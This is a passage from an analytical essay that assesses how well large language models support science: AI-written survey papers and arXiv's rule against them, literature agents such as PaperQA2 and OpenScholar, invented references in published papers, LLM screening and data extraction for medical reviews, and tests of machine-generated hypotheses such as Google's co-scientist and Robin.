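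Critical judgements also go out of date. After models had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Jedlička concluded that such results refute the strongest versions of the claim that LLMs only recombine what they have read. A sceptical review from 2024 or 2025 could now mislead readers as much as an enthusiastic one.

King wants experiments, not "rhetorical plausibility", to determine the quality of a hypothesis. King considers the insights in The AI Scientist's manuscripts mostly incremental and limited by the code the system starts from. King also plays down rediscovery, and thinks BACON mattered more for showing that a machine could carry out part of the discovery process in explicit steps than for the laws it recovered.

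King's comparison of systems shows how hard it is to weigh evidence in a survey. It lists a "primary limitation" for each system or pair of systems, and nearly all of these limitations concern scope or autonomy. For example, Adam could work only in a narrow domain, and The AI Scientist works only in software. No entry covers whether another laboratory has confirmed the system's results.

### Too many surveys, with the same references

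Ten surveys that mention a result count for much less than ten separate endorsements if their writers all worked from the same list of papers, and there is some evidence that they do.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* that surveys written by LLMs now overwhelm researchers, much as a DDoS attack floods a website with so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted between 2020 and 2024 on arXiv, where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. The number of surveys rose every year, and faster from about 2022. The number of people who had posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators also rose. Lin and colleagues also found more than five reviews of a single software standard, the Model Context Protocol, within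 about a month.

Lin and colleagues used a rough method to collect surveys, searching for titles with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy". This can include papers on code review or product reviews, and it misses surveys without such words in their titles. Reddy and Shojaee's title, for example, contains none of these four words.

To estimate how much of the growth was due to AI, Lin and colleagues ran an open-source detector, a program that scores how likely it is that an LLM wrote or helped to write a text. The average score rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Two other detectors gave the same general picture, with these increases in score from year to year:

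| Detector | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 23% | 11% | 31% | 42% |
| MAGE | 16% | 19% | 71% | 53% |

The acceleration is clear, but the scores were already rising before ChatGPT, so part of the increase probably has another cause. This kind of detector also does not distinguish a survey that a model invented from one that a person wrote and a model polished, so the scores are better evidence of a trend than of how any single survey was written. Lin and colleagues acknowledge false positives and suggest that a high score should lead to a closer look, not automatic rejection.

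Lin and colleagues compared ten recent surveys of one machine-learning topic and found that, on average, two of them shared about 60 to 70% of their references. They also report the Jaccard index, the number of references that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, two lists of 100 references with 65 in common have an index of 65/135, or 0.48. In another comparison, of surveys on similar topics, the index was below 0.3 before 2022 and above 0.5 afterwards.

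Ten surveys is a very small sample, and Lin and colleagues do not name the topic or explain how they picked the ten. High overlap can also occur without AI authorship, because a young topic may have only a few dozen central papers, which any competent writer would cite. Lin and colleagues call the overlap "not definitive proof" of AI authorship, which seems right. But ten surveys that share two thirds of their references are not ten independent endorsements, whether people or models wrote them.

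### arXiv's rule and who pays for it

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, LLMs had made them easy to produce, and most were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. It said it had never accepted many reviews, and had made exceptions for work of academic interest from known researchers. Other sections may follow if they see a similar rise.

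The rule should reduce the number of surveys, but it is less clear whether it will improve how they weigh evidence. Jarzębowicz and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, yet 11 of their 18 reviews had not assessed the quality of the studies they covered. Reddy and Shojaee's survey contained the GNoME sentence when it was published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field. Lin and colleagues would go further than the rule and have a senior reviewer judge the depth of each survey. They would also replace one-off surveys with shared online ones, where a model adds new papers, experts make corrections, and every change is logged.

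One objection to arXiv's rule is that it hurts junior authors. Peer review can take many months, and a doctoral student with a good survey may need it to be visible before the next job application. An academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* said that in computer science and AI, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status. Established professors need that status less. Some universities offer a substitute. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, told Stanford authors that they could post such papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. Anyone can do the same on an open repository such as Zenodo, though a paper there is likely to find fewer readers. The objection has some force, but the status that makes arXiv valuable to students also gives people a reason to post hasty surveys.

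In 2026 arXiv added a penalty that applies to papers of every kind. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check what an LLM wrote. Examples include references to papers that do not exist and leftover remarks from the model to its user. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that after such a find "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to 404 Media. The penalty would not apply to a survey for repeating an overstated claim from a real paper.

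## Can models find and summarise the literature reliably?

LLMs invent references because a plausible title with plausible authors continues a text well whether or not the paper exists. arXiv can now suspend an author for a year for including such references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with wrong details, such as the authors or the year. It also cites a benchmark of 13 LLMs with hallucination rates between 14% and 95%.

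The usual remedy for fabrication is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program fetches passages from real papers, and the LLM writes its answer from those passages and cites them. This prevents much of the fabrication but adds new sources of error.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

PaperQA2 is a literature agent from FutureHouse, the laboratory behind Robin. It is a good system to follow because its developers removed or changed one part at a time and measured the effect, as *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes.

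An LLM first turns the user's question into search keywords, and poorly chosen keywords miss relevant papers. A search for "heart attack", for example, can miss a paper that only uses "myocardial infarction". PaperQA2 can look at the results and search again. A version of PaperQA2 that followed a fixed sequence of actions was significantly less accurate, which its developers attribute to the papers it failed to find. Medical reviewers need an exhaustive search, however, and the scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that LLMs can write the search syntax but cannot yet run the search reliably enough on their own.

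OpenScholar, a rival system, searches only its collection of 45 million open-access papers, so it probably misses a good deal of work behind paywalls. PaperQA2 also follows citations to and from the relevant papers it has already found, which significantly raised the share of questions for which it found the right paper. The gain in correct answers was less certain (p = 0.069).

The program then cuts the papers into passages and ranks them. It converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers, and keeps the 30 passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Passages with similar wording may still be irrelevant, so an LLM scores each one and summarises what it contributes to the question. Skarlinski and colleagues found that this LLM step significantly improved accuracy with a strong model but made the answers worse with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.

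The LLM then reads the best summaries. Too few may leave out the key passage, and too many may distract the model. In Skarlinski and colleagues' runs, precision was highest with 15 passages and the number of correct answers was highest with five, the opposite of the pattern they had expected. Errors also arise when software converts a PDF into text. Better conversion made no significant difference on their benchmark, where one passage usually contains the answer, but the developers found it crucial for tables. Summarising a single article is easier. Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, gave Google's Gemini 246 articles on information systems and judged its summaries acceptably reliable but its reflections on the articles hardly insightful.

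An LLM may cite sources that do not support its claims. FutureHouse used PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes, at about $4.50 each, and asked experts to grade 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia pages without knowing where each came from. Among statements with a citation, the source did not support about one in seven of PaperQA2's, compared with more than one in four of Wikipedia's. Roughly half of PaperQA2's unsupported statements were errors of reasoning, and most of the others had the wrong citation. Doing better than Wikipedia is an achievement, but a scientist would not accept a review article in which one in seven cited claims lacks support.

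The last step is checking the summary, which OpenScholar does by assessing and revising its own draft. A model that misread a passage once may misread it again, though. Human checkers can go wrong too, because a fluent explanation probably persuades them of some claims that the evidence alone would not. FutureHouse tested a related tool that looks for contradictions between a paper's claims and the rest of the literature. Experts who saw the tool's reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions it reported. When experts judged claims from the same passages without its reasoning, they agreed with the tool on 60% of claims and with each other on 76%. The two tests used different mixtures of claims, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

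### PaperQA2 and OpenScholar against specialists

FutureHouse's main test was LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions. The answer to each is in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, so a system has to find the paper and read it. Nine people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related science answered a share of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and were offered $3 to $12 per question for doing well.

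PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the questions. It was right on 85.2% of those it answered, while the people were right on 73.8% of those they answered. Over all the questions, including those left unanswered, the scores were 66.0% and 67.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The word "superhuman" in the title is therefore based on PaperQA2's precision, since it did not find more correct answers than the people did. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 101 of the questions after most of the engineering was finished, and PaperQA2 did about as well on those, so they had probably not tuned it to the test.

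Akari Asai, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington published OpenScholar in *Nature* in February 2026. The model, its index of papers and its data are all public, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, while GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time. OpenScholar also beat GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness on ScholarQABench, a benchmark built by OpenScholar's own developers. PaperQA2's developers also built their own benchmark, LitQA2.

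UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* notes that 16 PhD-level experts evaluated OpenScholar. They preferred its answers to those of human specialists between 50% and 70% of the time, depending on the version. Length probably explains part of this preference. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions and 424 for the specialists. The OpenScholar paper attributes the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth, which are easier to achieve in a longer answer. A fairer comparison would have given everyone the same word limit.

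### Invented references in published papers

Researchers do not always use systems like these or check the results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each cited title in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail to match because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the team counted only failures above the rate before ChatGPT.

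By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central's journal articles and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science). Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, which is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without looking them up. Journals rarely catch them. When the team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

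Other counts are much lower. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. Assuming about 50 references per paper and 1.4 fabrications per affected paper, the 2026 figure is roughly 1 reference in 10,000, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 in 10,000 for PubMed Central a few months earlier. Zhao's estimate is a statistical excess, which can include real references that became harder to match for some other reason, and Topaz's count of individual fabrications misses doubtful ones. The true rate may therefore lie between the two, but both studies show a steep rise.

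Checks within single fields show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education by hand and confirmed 30, in 14 papers. One had a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, which a title search would miss.

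Zhao and colleagues point out that citing a real paper for something it does not claim is more common than inventing a reference, and harder to detect. They also found that the real references in affected papers favour already prominent authors, so a model may narrow what a scientist reads even when the references it gives are real.

### Can an agent find and organise what an expert would cite?

Each LitQA2 question requires finding one paper, but a survey needs most of the important ones. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 72 highly cited surveys about LLMs. Each survey has a diagram that sorts its topic into categories, and the researchers mapped 3,815 cited papers onto those diagrams. They then gave only the topics to seven "deep research" agents, commercial products that search the web in many steps and write a report.

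OpenAI's o3, the best of the seven tested, found 20.9% of the papers in the experts' diagrams, and the other six found between 3% and 15%. The team later tested three newer agents with a neutral description of each topic, so that they could not look up the survey by its title.

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Share of expert-cited papers found | Share of listed papers that experts cited |
|---|---|---|---|
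| o3 | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

The newer agents found more relevant papers mostly by listing more papers. No agent could be expected to reach 100%, since even surveys of the same topic shared only about two thirds of their references in Lin and colleagues' comparison. But 25% is still poor compared with that overlap.

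In a separate test, the team handed LLMs the experts' papers and asked them only to organise them. One measure of success is the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (max RI − E[RI])

RI is the share of all pairs of papers on which two groupings agree, either by putting both papers in the same category or by separating them. E[RI] is the RI expected by chance, so the adjusted score is about 0 for random sorting and 1, or 100%, for a perfect match. Sem-Path, another measure, compares the chain of headings above each paper, from the most general to the most specific. To help interpret these scores, the team asked two people to independently organise the papers from ten of the surveys.

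| Comparison, on ten surveys | ARI | Sem-Path | Sem-Path after adjusting for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 22.9% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| Annotators with the published survey | 46.3% | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| LLMs with the published survey | 35.8% | 28.2% | 38.7% |

Measured by ARI, the LLMs agree with the published survey more than the two people agree with each other, so a low ARI alone is not evidence of bad sorting. The LLMs' headings look much worse, scoring only slightly higher on Sem-Path than a list with no organisation, which scores 27.5%. Their category trees have three to four levels, while the experts' have nearly five. When the team asked GPT-5 for about five levels, it produced them by splitting the papers into tiny categories, two thirds of which held a single paper.

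The human scores need some caution, because the two annotators were graduate students in computer science, not specialists in each topic, and ten surveys is a small sample. The annotators were also supposed to work without seeing the published diagrams. But in the one example the team prints, the student's tree puts the papers into the same groups as the published one and changes only some of the headings ("Tool Creation" becomes "Tool Development"). Both trees put a survey of knowledge graphs by itself under long-term memory. Somebody working from titles and abstracts might do the same independently, but it seems unlikely. If the student remembered the published survey, the human scores are too high.

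### Screening records for medical reviews

The most careful trials come from medicine, where people may read thousands of titles and abstracts to find the studies for one systematic review. Screeners are judged on sensitivity, the share of relevant records they keep, and specificity, the share of irrelevant records they reject.

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, 100 of them relevant, and a model screens them with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 90 relevant studies and misses 10. It rejects 95% of the 4,900 irrelevant records and passes the other 245. The reviewers now have 335 records to read instead of 5,000, and about a quarter of those are relevant.

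Measured results vary widely. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested otto-SR, their LLM system for the whole review process, against pairs of human screeners. The conference abstract of the same title reports that the test covered 32,357 records from five reviews and that the screeners were graduate-level researchers. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* compares four general models on five clinical questions. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on freely available Llama and Mistral models. The table applies each result to the same 5,000 records.

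| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant studies missed, of 100 | Irrelevant records passed, of 4,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 95% | 10 | 245 |
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 3 | 103 |
| Human pairs in the otto-SR trial | 81.7% | 98.1% | 18 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 97% | 15 | 147 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 93% | 12 | 343 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 6 | 735 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 6 | 980 |
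| Llama and Mistral, average over all prompts | 83.6% | 36.6% | 16 | 3,107 |

The rows come from different reviews, so small differences mean little. But pairs of human reviewers missed more relevant studies than most of the models did, which weakens the assumption that human screening is the standard to measure against. Results also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In the last row, a model given a careless prompt lets through most of the irrelevant records and still misses one in six relevant studies.

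Most reviewers would rather read extra records than lose a study, as *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* explains. Whether ten missed studies matter depends on what they contain. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, takes a weighted average. If the missed studies would have carried a share m of the total weight, the pooled result is off by

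error = m × (average effect in the found studies − average effect in the missed studies)

Suppose the 90 trials of a drug that were found show an average fall in blood pressure of 8 points, and the ten that were missed show an average fall of 6. If all the trials carry equal weight, m is 0.1 and the error is 0.2 points, too small for a doctor to notice. If one of the missed trials is so large that the ten together carry half the weight, the error is 1 point.

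Rare side effects are a greater worry. If only four of the 100 studies recorded a particular harm and the model misses ten at random, the chance of losing at least one of the four is about 35%. The misses may not be random, since a model that judges by abstracts could drop several studies that mention the harm only in the full text. Each missed study also matters more in a small review. One of the five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* had 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records, so a sensitivity of 90% would lose two. Ten missing papers out of 100 hardly matter to a scientist who only wants an overview of a field.

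### Extracting data from the studies

After screening, reviewers copy numbers and descriptions from each study into a table. Cao and colleagues report 93.1% accuracy for otto-SR and 79.7% for people on 4,495 data points from seven reviews. Results from other tests are more mixed. The system in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* was about 75% accurate on a later validation set and 96% accurate on an external one, and its developers call its handling of numbers inadequate. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of items and made errors in 5.2%.

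Models seem more likely to omit information than to report it incorrectly. All the models in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) had high precision but omitted key information, and prompts written for the particular review recovered up to 15% more. A person who checks only the filled cells of a table will miss these omissions.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested a workflow that a cautious team would probably choose. Successive versions of Claude extracted data for ongoing reviews, and a person verified the data. Judges who did not know which method had produced each entry compared the results with traditional extraction. Even with this design, the researchers found it hard to track working time consistently, so claims about hours saved deserve some scepticism.

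Tests of newer models tend to be small. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 165 abstracts from one review. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies. Better models have probably reduced the error rates, but a test on eight studies is too small to measure by how much.

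### Do reviews made this way reach different conclusions?

Accuracy on records and data points matters to doctors only if it changes what a review concludes. Cao's team came closest to testing this. In two days, otto-SR redid and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which have a reputation for rigour. The team estimated that this would take about 12 work-years by traditional methods. It then compared the pooled results with the originals, but a changed result could come just as easily from studies published since the original review as from the system's choices. A cleaner test, which none of these trials ran, would give a human team and the system the same question and cut-off date, then ask a guideline panel that didn't know who did which review whether its recommendation would differ.

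So far, the evidence supports using models to answer narrow questions with sources that the reader opens, to act as one of two screeners, and to fill in descriptive data for a person to verify. It does not support handing a whole survey over to a model. A researcher can catch an invented reference with a quick search, but if the model misses a relevant study, the finished review contains nothing to check.

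## Are machine-generated hypotheses new, and do they turn out to be true?

The idea that a hypothesis can lie unnoticed in the literature is older than LLMs. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder that affects the fingers. Nobody had published on fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. King treats this as the classic case of literature-based discovery. Swanson's hypothesis was new, but its parts were already in print, and much of the argument about LLM hypotheses is over how new such an idea is.

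### From a question to a short list

In most systems, a scientist supplies a question and the system collects context, usually by fetching papers. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Similarity search fetches passages that resemble the question. Knowledge-graph search uses a map of concepts and their relations, and can also reach work in distant fields. Similarity search is more common and tends to keep ideas close to existing work. In one comparison the survey cites, a graph-based method scored 3.83 for novelty and a plain prompt scored 2.44.

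The LLM then produces many candidate ideas, and other copies of it criticise, rank and rewrite them. Google's co-scientist, which Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, introduced as a "virtual scientific collaborator", is a well-known example. Separate agents generate hypotheses, review them, run a tournament and improve the leaders, while a supervisor agent divides the work. As PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* explains, the tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. When hypothesis A, rated R_A, meets hypothesis B, rated R_B, its expected score is

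E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the match its rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a hypothesis rated 1200 that beats one rated 1400 gains about 24 points. It would gain 16 for beating an equal.

An LLM judges these matches, so a high rating means that an LLM preferred the idea to its rivals. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism and re-ranking can only reorder what the underlying model already tends to produce. It cites an analysis in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success on scientific tasks, and the software around the model for 1.5%. The argument seems a little too strong for systems that search the literature again between rounds, because the search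 can bring in new material, but it holds for the ranking step itself. After the last round, scientists receive a short list and decide what to test.

### Ratings before and after somebody did the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of machine-generated and human research ideas. It covered natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. In the study, 49 NLP researchers each wrote an idea on a set topic, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers rated the ideas without knowing their origin. The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, significantly higher in statistical terms than the humans' 4.84, but scored slightly lower for feasibility.

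The system first produced about 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only around 200 of them were distinct. When asked for more ideas, the model soon gave mostly repeats.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by an LLM, to 43 researchers to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. The LLM's ideas scored significantly lower than they had as proposals on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher. Reviewers reading a one-page proposal apparently could not see problems that became clear after 100 hours of work. Random assignment matters because researchers who choose their own projects might put more effort into ideas they like. Forty-three projects in one branch of computing is a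 small sample, and the LLM dates from 2024, but no other study in this area compares ratings of the same ideas before and after the work.

Some machine-generated ideas that look new are also copied from existing work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by LLM systems, whereas reviewers normally start by assuming that a proposal is original. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledgement. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers whose work had been copied. Plagiarism software missed them because it looks for matching words, and the LLM had changed the words. A reviewer who doesn't know the original paper would probably be right to judge such a proposal feasible but would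 mistake it for novel.

### What thousands of scientists made of ideas from their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) invited scientists to judge LLM-generated hypotheses about the subjects of their own preprints, 121,640 in all, from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Scientists are better placed than most people to judge ideas about a subject they have written on. An LLM first extracted the scientific puzzle, its background and the scientists' own hypotheses from each preprint. The team discarded any background that gave away the scientists' answer, then asked 26 LLMs to propose hypotheses from what was left. It avoided arXiv because LLMs train on its papers and could have remembered the answers.

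Each author rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, about one for every 18 preprints, and 5,259 of them gave usable ratings.

Bao and colleagues found that the models almost never proposed null hypotheses, which predict that something people expect to matter does not (for example, that a diet will leave blood pressure unchanged). The human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but each of the 26 models did so much less often. The models still proposed fewer when they searched the web or read the paper's introduction. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

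LLMs likely propose few null hypotheses partly because scientists seldom publish failures, so few appear in the training data. Training a model to please its users could also play a part, though Bao and colleagues found that models without such training did not consistently propose more nulls. Records of failure can be valuable. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new vanadium compounds than experienced chemists did. Human authors' rate of proposing nulls is only 0.8%, so the missing nulls would hardly be noticed in any one project, but a field that took most of its hypotheses from LLMs could go a long time without anyone asking whether an accepted effect exists.

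The evidence on variety is mixed. In Bao's study, ideas from the 19 ordinary chat models clustered together, while those from the seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as varied as the human authors' ideas. But Bisht and colleagues found that 12 frontier models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. The two teams used different questions, so both could be right. Bao's result does suggest that LLMs' ideas need not be similar.

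The scientists also narrowed the range of ideas by preferring hypotheses that resembled their own work. A higher rating for probability raised their willingness to pursue an idea more than twice as much as a higher rating for novelty did, so they could reject a surprising idea even when the model proposed one. These results are based on stated intentions, and the respondents knew that AI had written the hypotheses. Experts did not rate human and machine ideas side by side, so the study cannot show which are better, and nobody tested any of the ideas in a laboratory.

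Bao and colleagues also had LLMs rate the hypotheses by the same rubric, which is directly relevant to the tournaments. No LLM's ratings correlated with the experts' above r = 0.35 on any dimension, so they explained at most about 12% of the variation. The LLMs rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas experts gave weak ideas low scores. The LLMs also preferred machine-generated ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave LLM hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own 4.36.

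In a tournament, the judge compares two ideas, which is easier than scoring them. The judges agreed with the experts 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and their preferences shifted when the team reworded the question. A small model trained on the experts' own preferences did better, reaching 69% for novelty in biology. Newer general models may also have improved. A judge that agrees with experts 55% of the time can still produce a ranking that looks reliable, because many matches average out its random errors but not its consistent biases.

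### Liver fibrosis

Ratings are only predictions of experimental results. The fullest published experiment on the co-scientist's hypotheses is about liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver injury. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the system for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter the activity of genes without altering their sequence. PsyPost reports that the team used a single, carefully prepared prompt. The system recommended drugs against three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the senior scientist at Stanford, picked two other epigenomic targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

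The team tested the drugs in organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They triggered scarring with TGFβ, a signalling protein. The cells that make collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under the microscope, and the team measured how much of the glow each drug prevented and any damage to the cells.

| Target | Who proposed it | Result in the organoids |
|---|---|---|
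| HDACs | Co-scientist | Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, blocked fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-scientist | All three drugs tested blocked fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | No benefit, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No benefit |

Two successes out of three for the system, against none out of two for the human, is weak evidence that the system chooses better targets. If two of the five targets were going to work and the five had been divided at random, both would have been among the system's three 30% of the time. The human picks also came from only one scientist, who took part in the study and knew which picks were whose.

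Vorinostat was not a new idea for the liver either. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite earlier work in which it made scar-forming cells less active in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Steven O'Reilly, a fibrosis researcher at the company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. Peltz had similar grounds for choosing EZH2, since drugs against it had reduced fibrosis in two mouse models. The organoid tests supported only one of the two choices.

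The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease, so a drug that works through the immune system would fail in them. The team also added each drug together with TGFβ, which shows that vorinostat can prevent scarring from starting, but most patients already have scars when they first see a doctor. The laboratory work is otherwise thorough. The team ran many batches, included three drugs already known to work, and confirmed the loss of collagen-making cells by several methods. Vorinostat also reversed 91% of the changes that TGFβ had made to how the cells pack their DNA. Guan and colleagues, several of whom work for Google's parent company, report no replication by an outside laboratory.

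### The gene-transfer hypothesis

In the second co-scientist case, a laboratory already had the answer. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, build their own protein shells and travel in them from cell to cell. A shell needs a tail to inject DNA into a new cell, and it takes one from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had spread to many different species. They found that the shells leave the cell without tails and then attach to the tails of phages from various species, each of which lets the DNA enter a different host.

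*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist matched the experimental answer. Costa called it "a mirror of the experimental results", according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). The group had been thinking about the topic for over ten years and had recent unpublished experiments on it when they put the question to the system, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

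This was a retrospective test, though a strong one, because the answer itself was unpublished. How much of it was already in print is disputed. In 2023 Penadés's group had reported, in the title of a *Cell Host & Microbe* paper, that these elements steal phage tails to spread. *New Scientist* reported that this paper was among the system's inputs. The system still had to get from tails inside the same cell to free-floating tails from other species' phages. Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

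Both sides seem right about the facts. The system took one good step from a paper that had come close to the answer, much as Swanson did with fish oil. The "decade" in the headlines is mostly the time it took to build the evidence and do the experiments. It is hard to say how difficult the step was without a comparison with microbiologists who had read the 2023 paper and been told that the question had an answer. The wording of the question may also have helped the system, because the group that wrote it already knew the answer and would have found it hard to keep the question neutral.

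Gottweis and colleagues also assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and say that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. That research would test the hypotheses prospectively, and will be more informative than the test that made the news.

### Robin and the eye

Robin, the FutureHouse system, worked on a problem with no known answer. It proposed ripasudil as a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration. The main experiments behind this proposal used ARPE-19 cells, a standard laboratory line of human retinal cells, and compared each drug with untreated cells. Robin also proposed measuring gene activity, which showed a rise in ABCA1, a pump that moves fats out of cells. Ghareeb and colleagues suggest that ABCA1 could itself be a drug target.

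Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working on the same raw data confirmed the conclusions of Robin's data-analysis agent. Both analyses found that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake of debris, but the agent's estimate of the increase was more than four times the human one, an important difference for anyone choosing a dose. Finding a problem with the cells or the beads would also require repeating the experiment, because a second analysis of the same data cannot reveal one.

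Several more steps separate this result from a benefit to patients. Robin inferred from the literature that helping these cells clear debris would slow the disease, but the experiments tested only whether a drug increases clearance, not whether increased clearance slows the disease. FutureHouse's later work in primary cells, taken directly from human donors, makes the laboratory effect more credible, but it comes from the same team.

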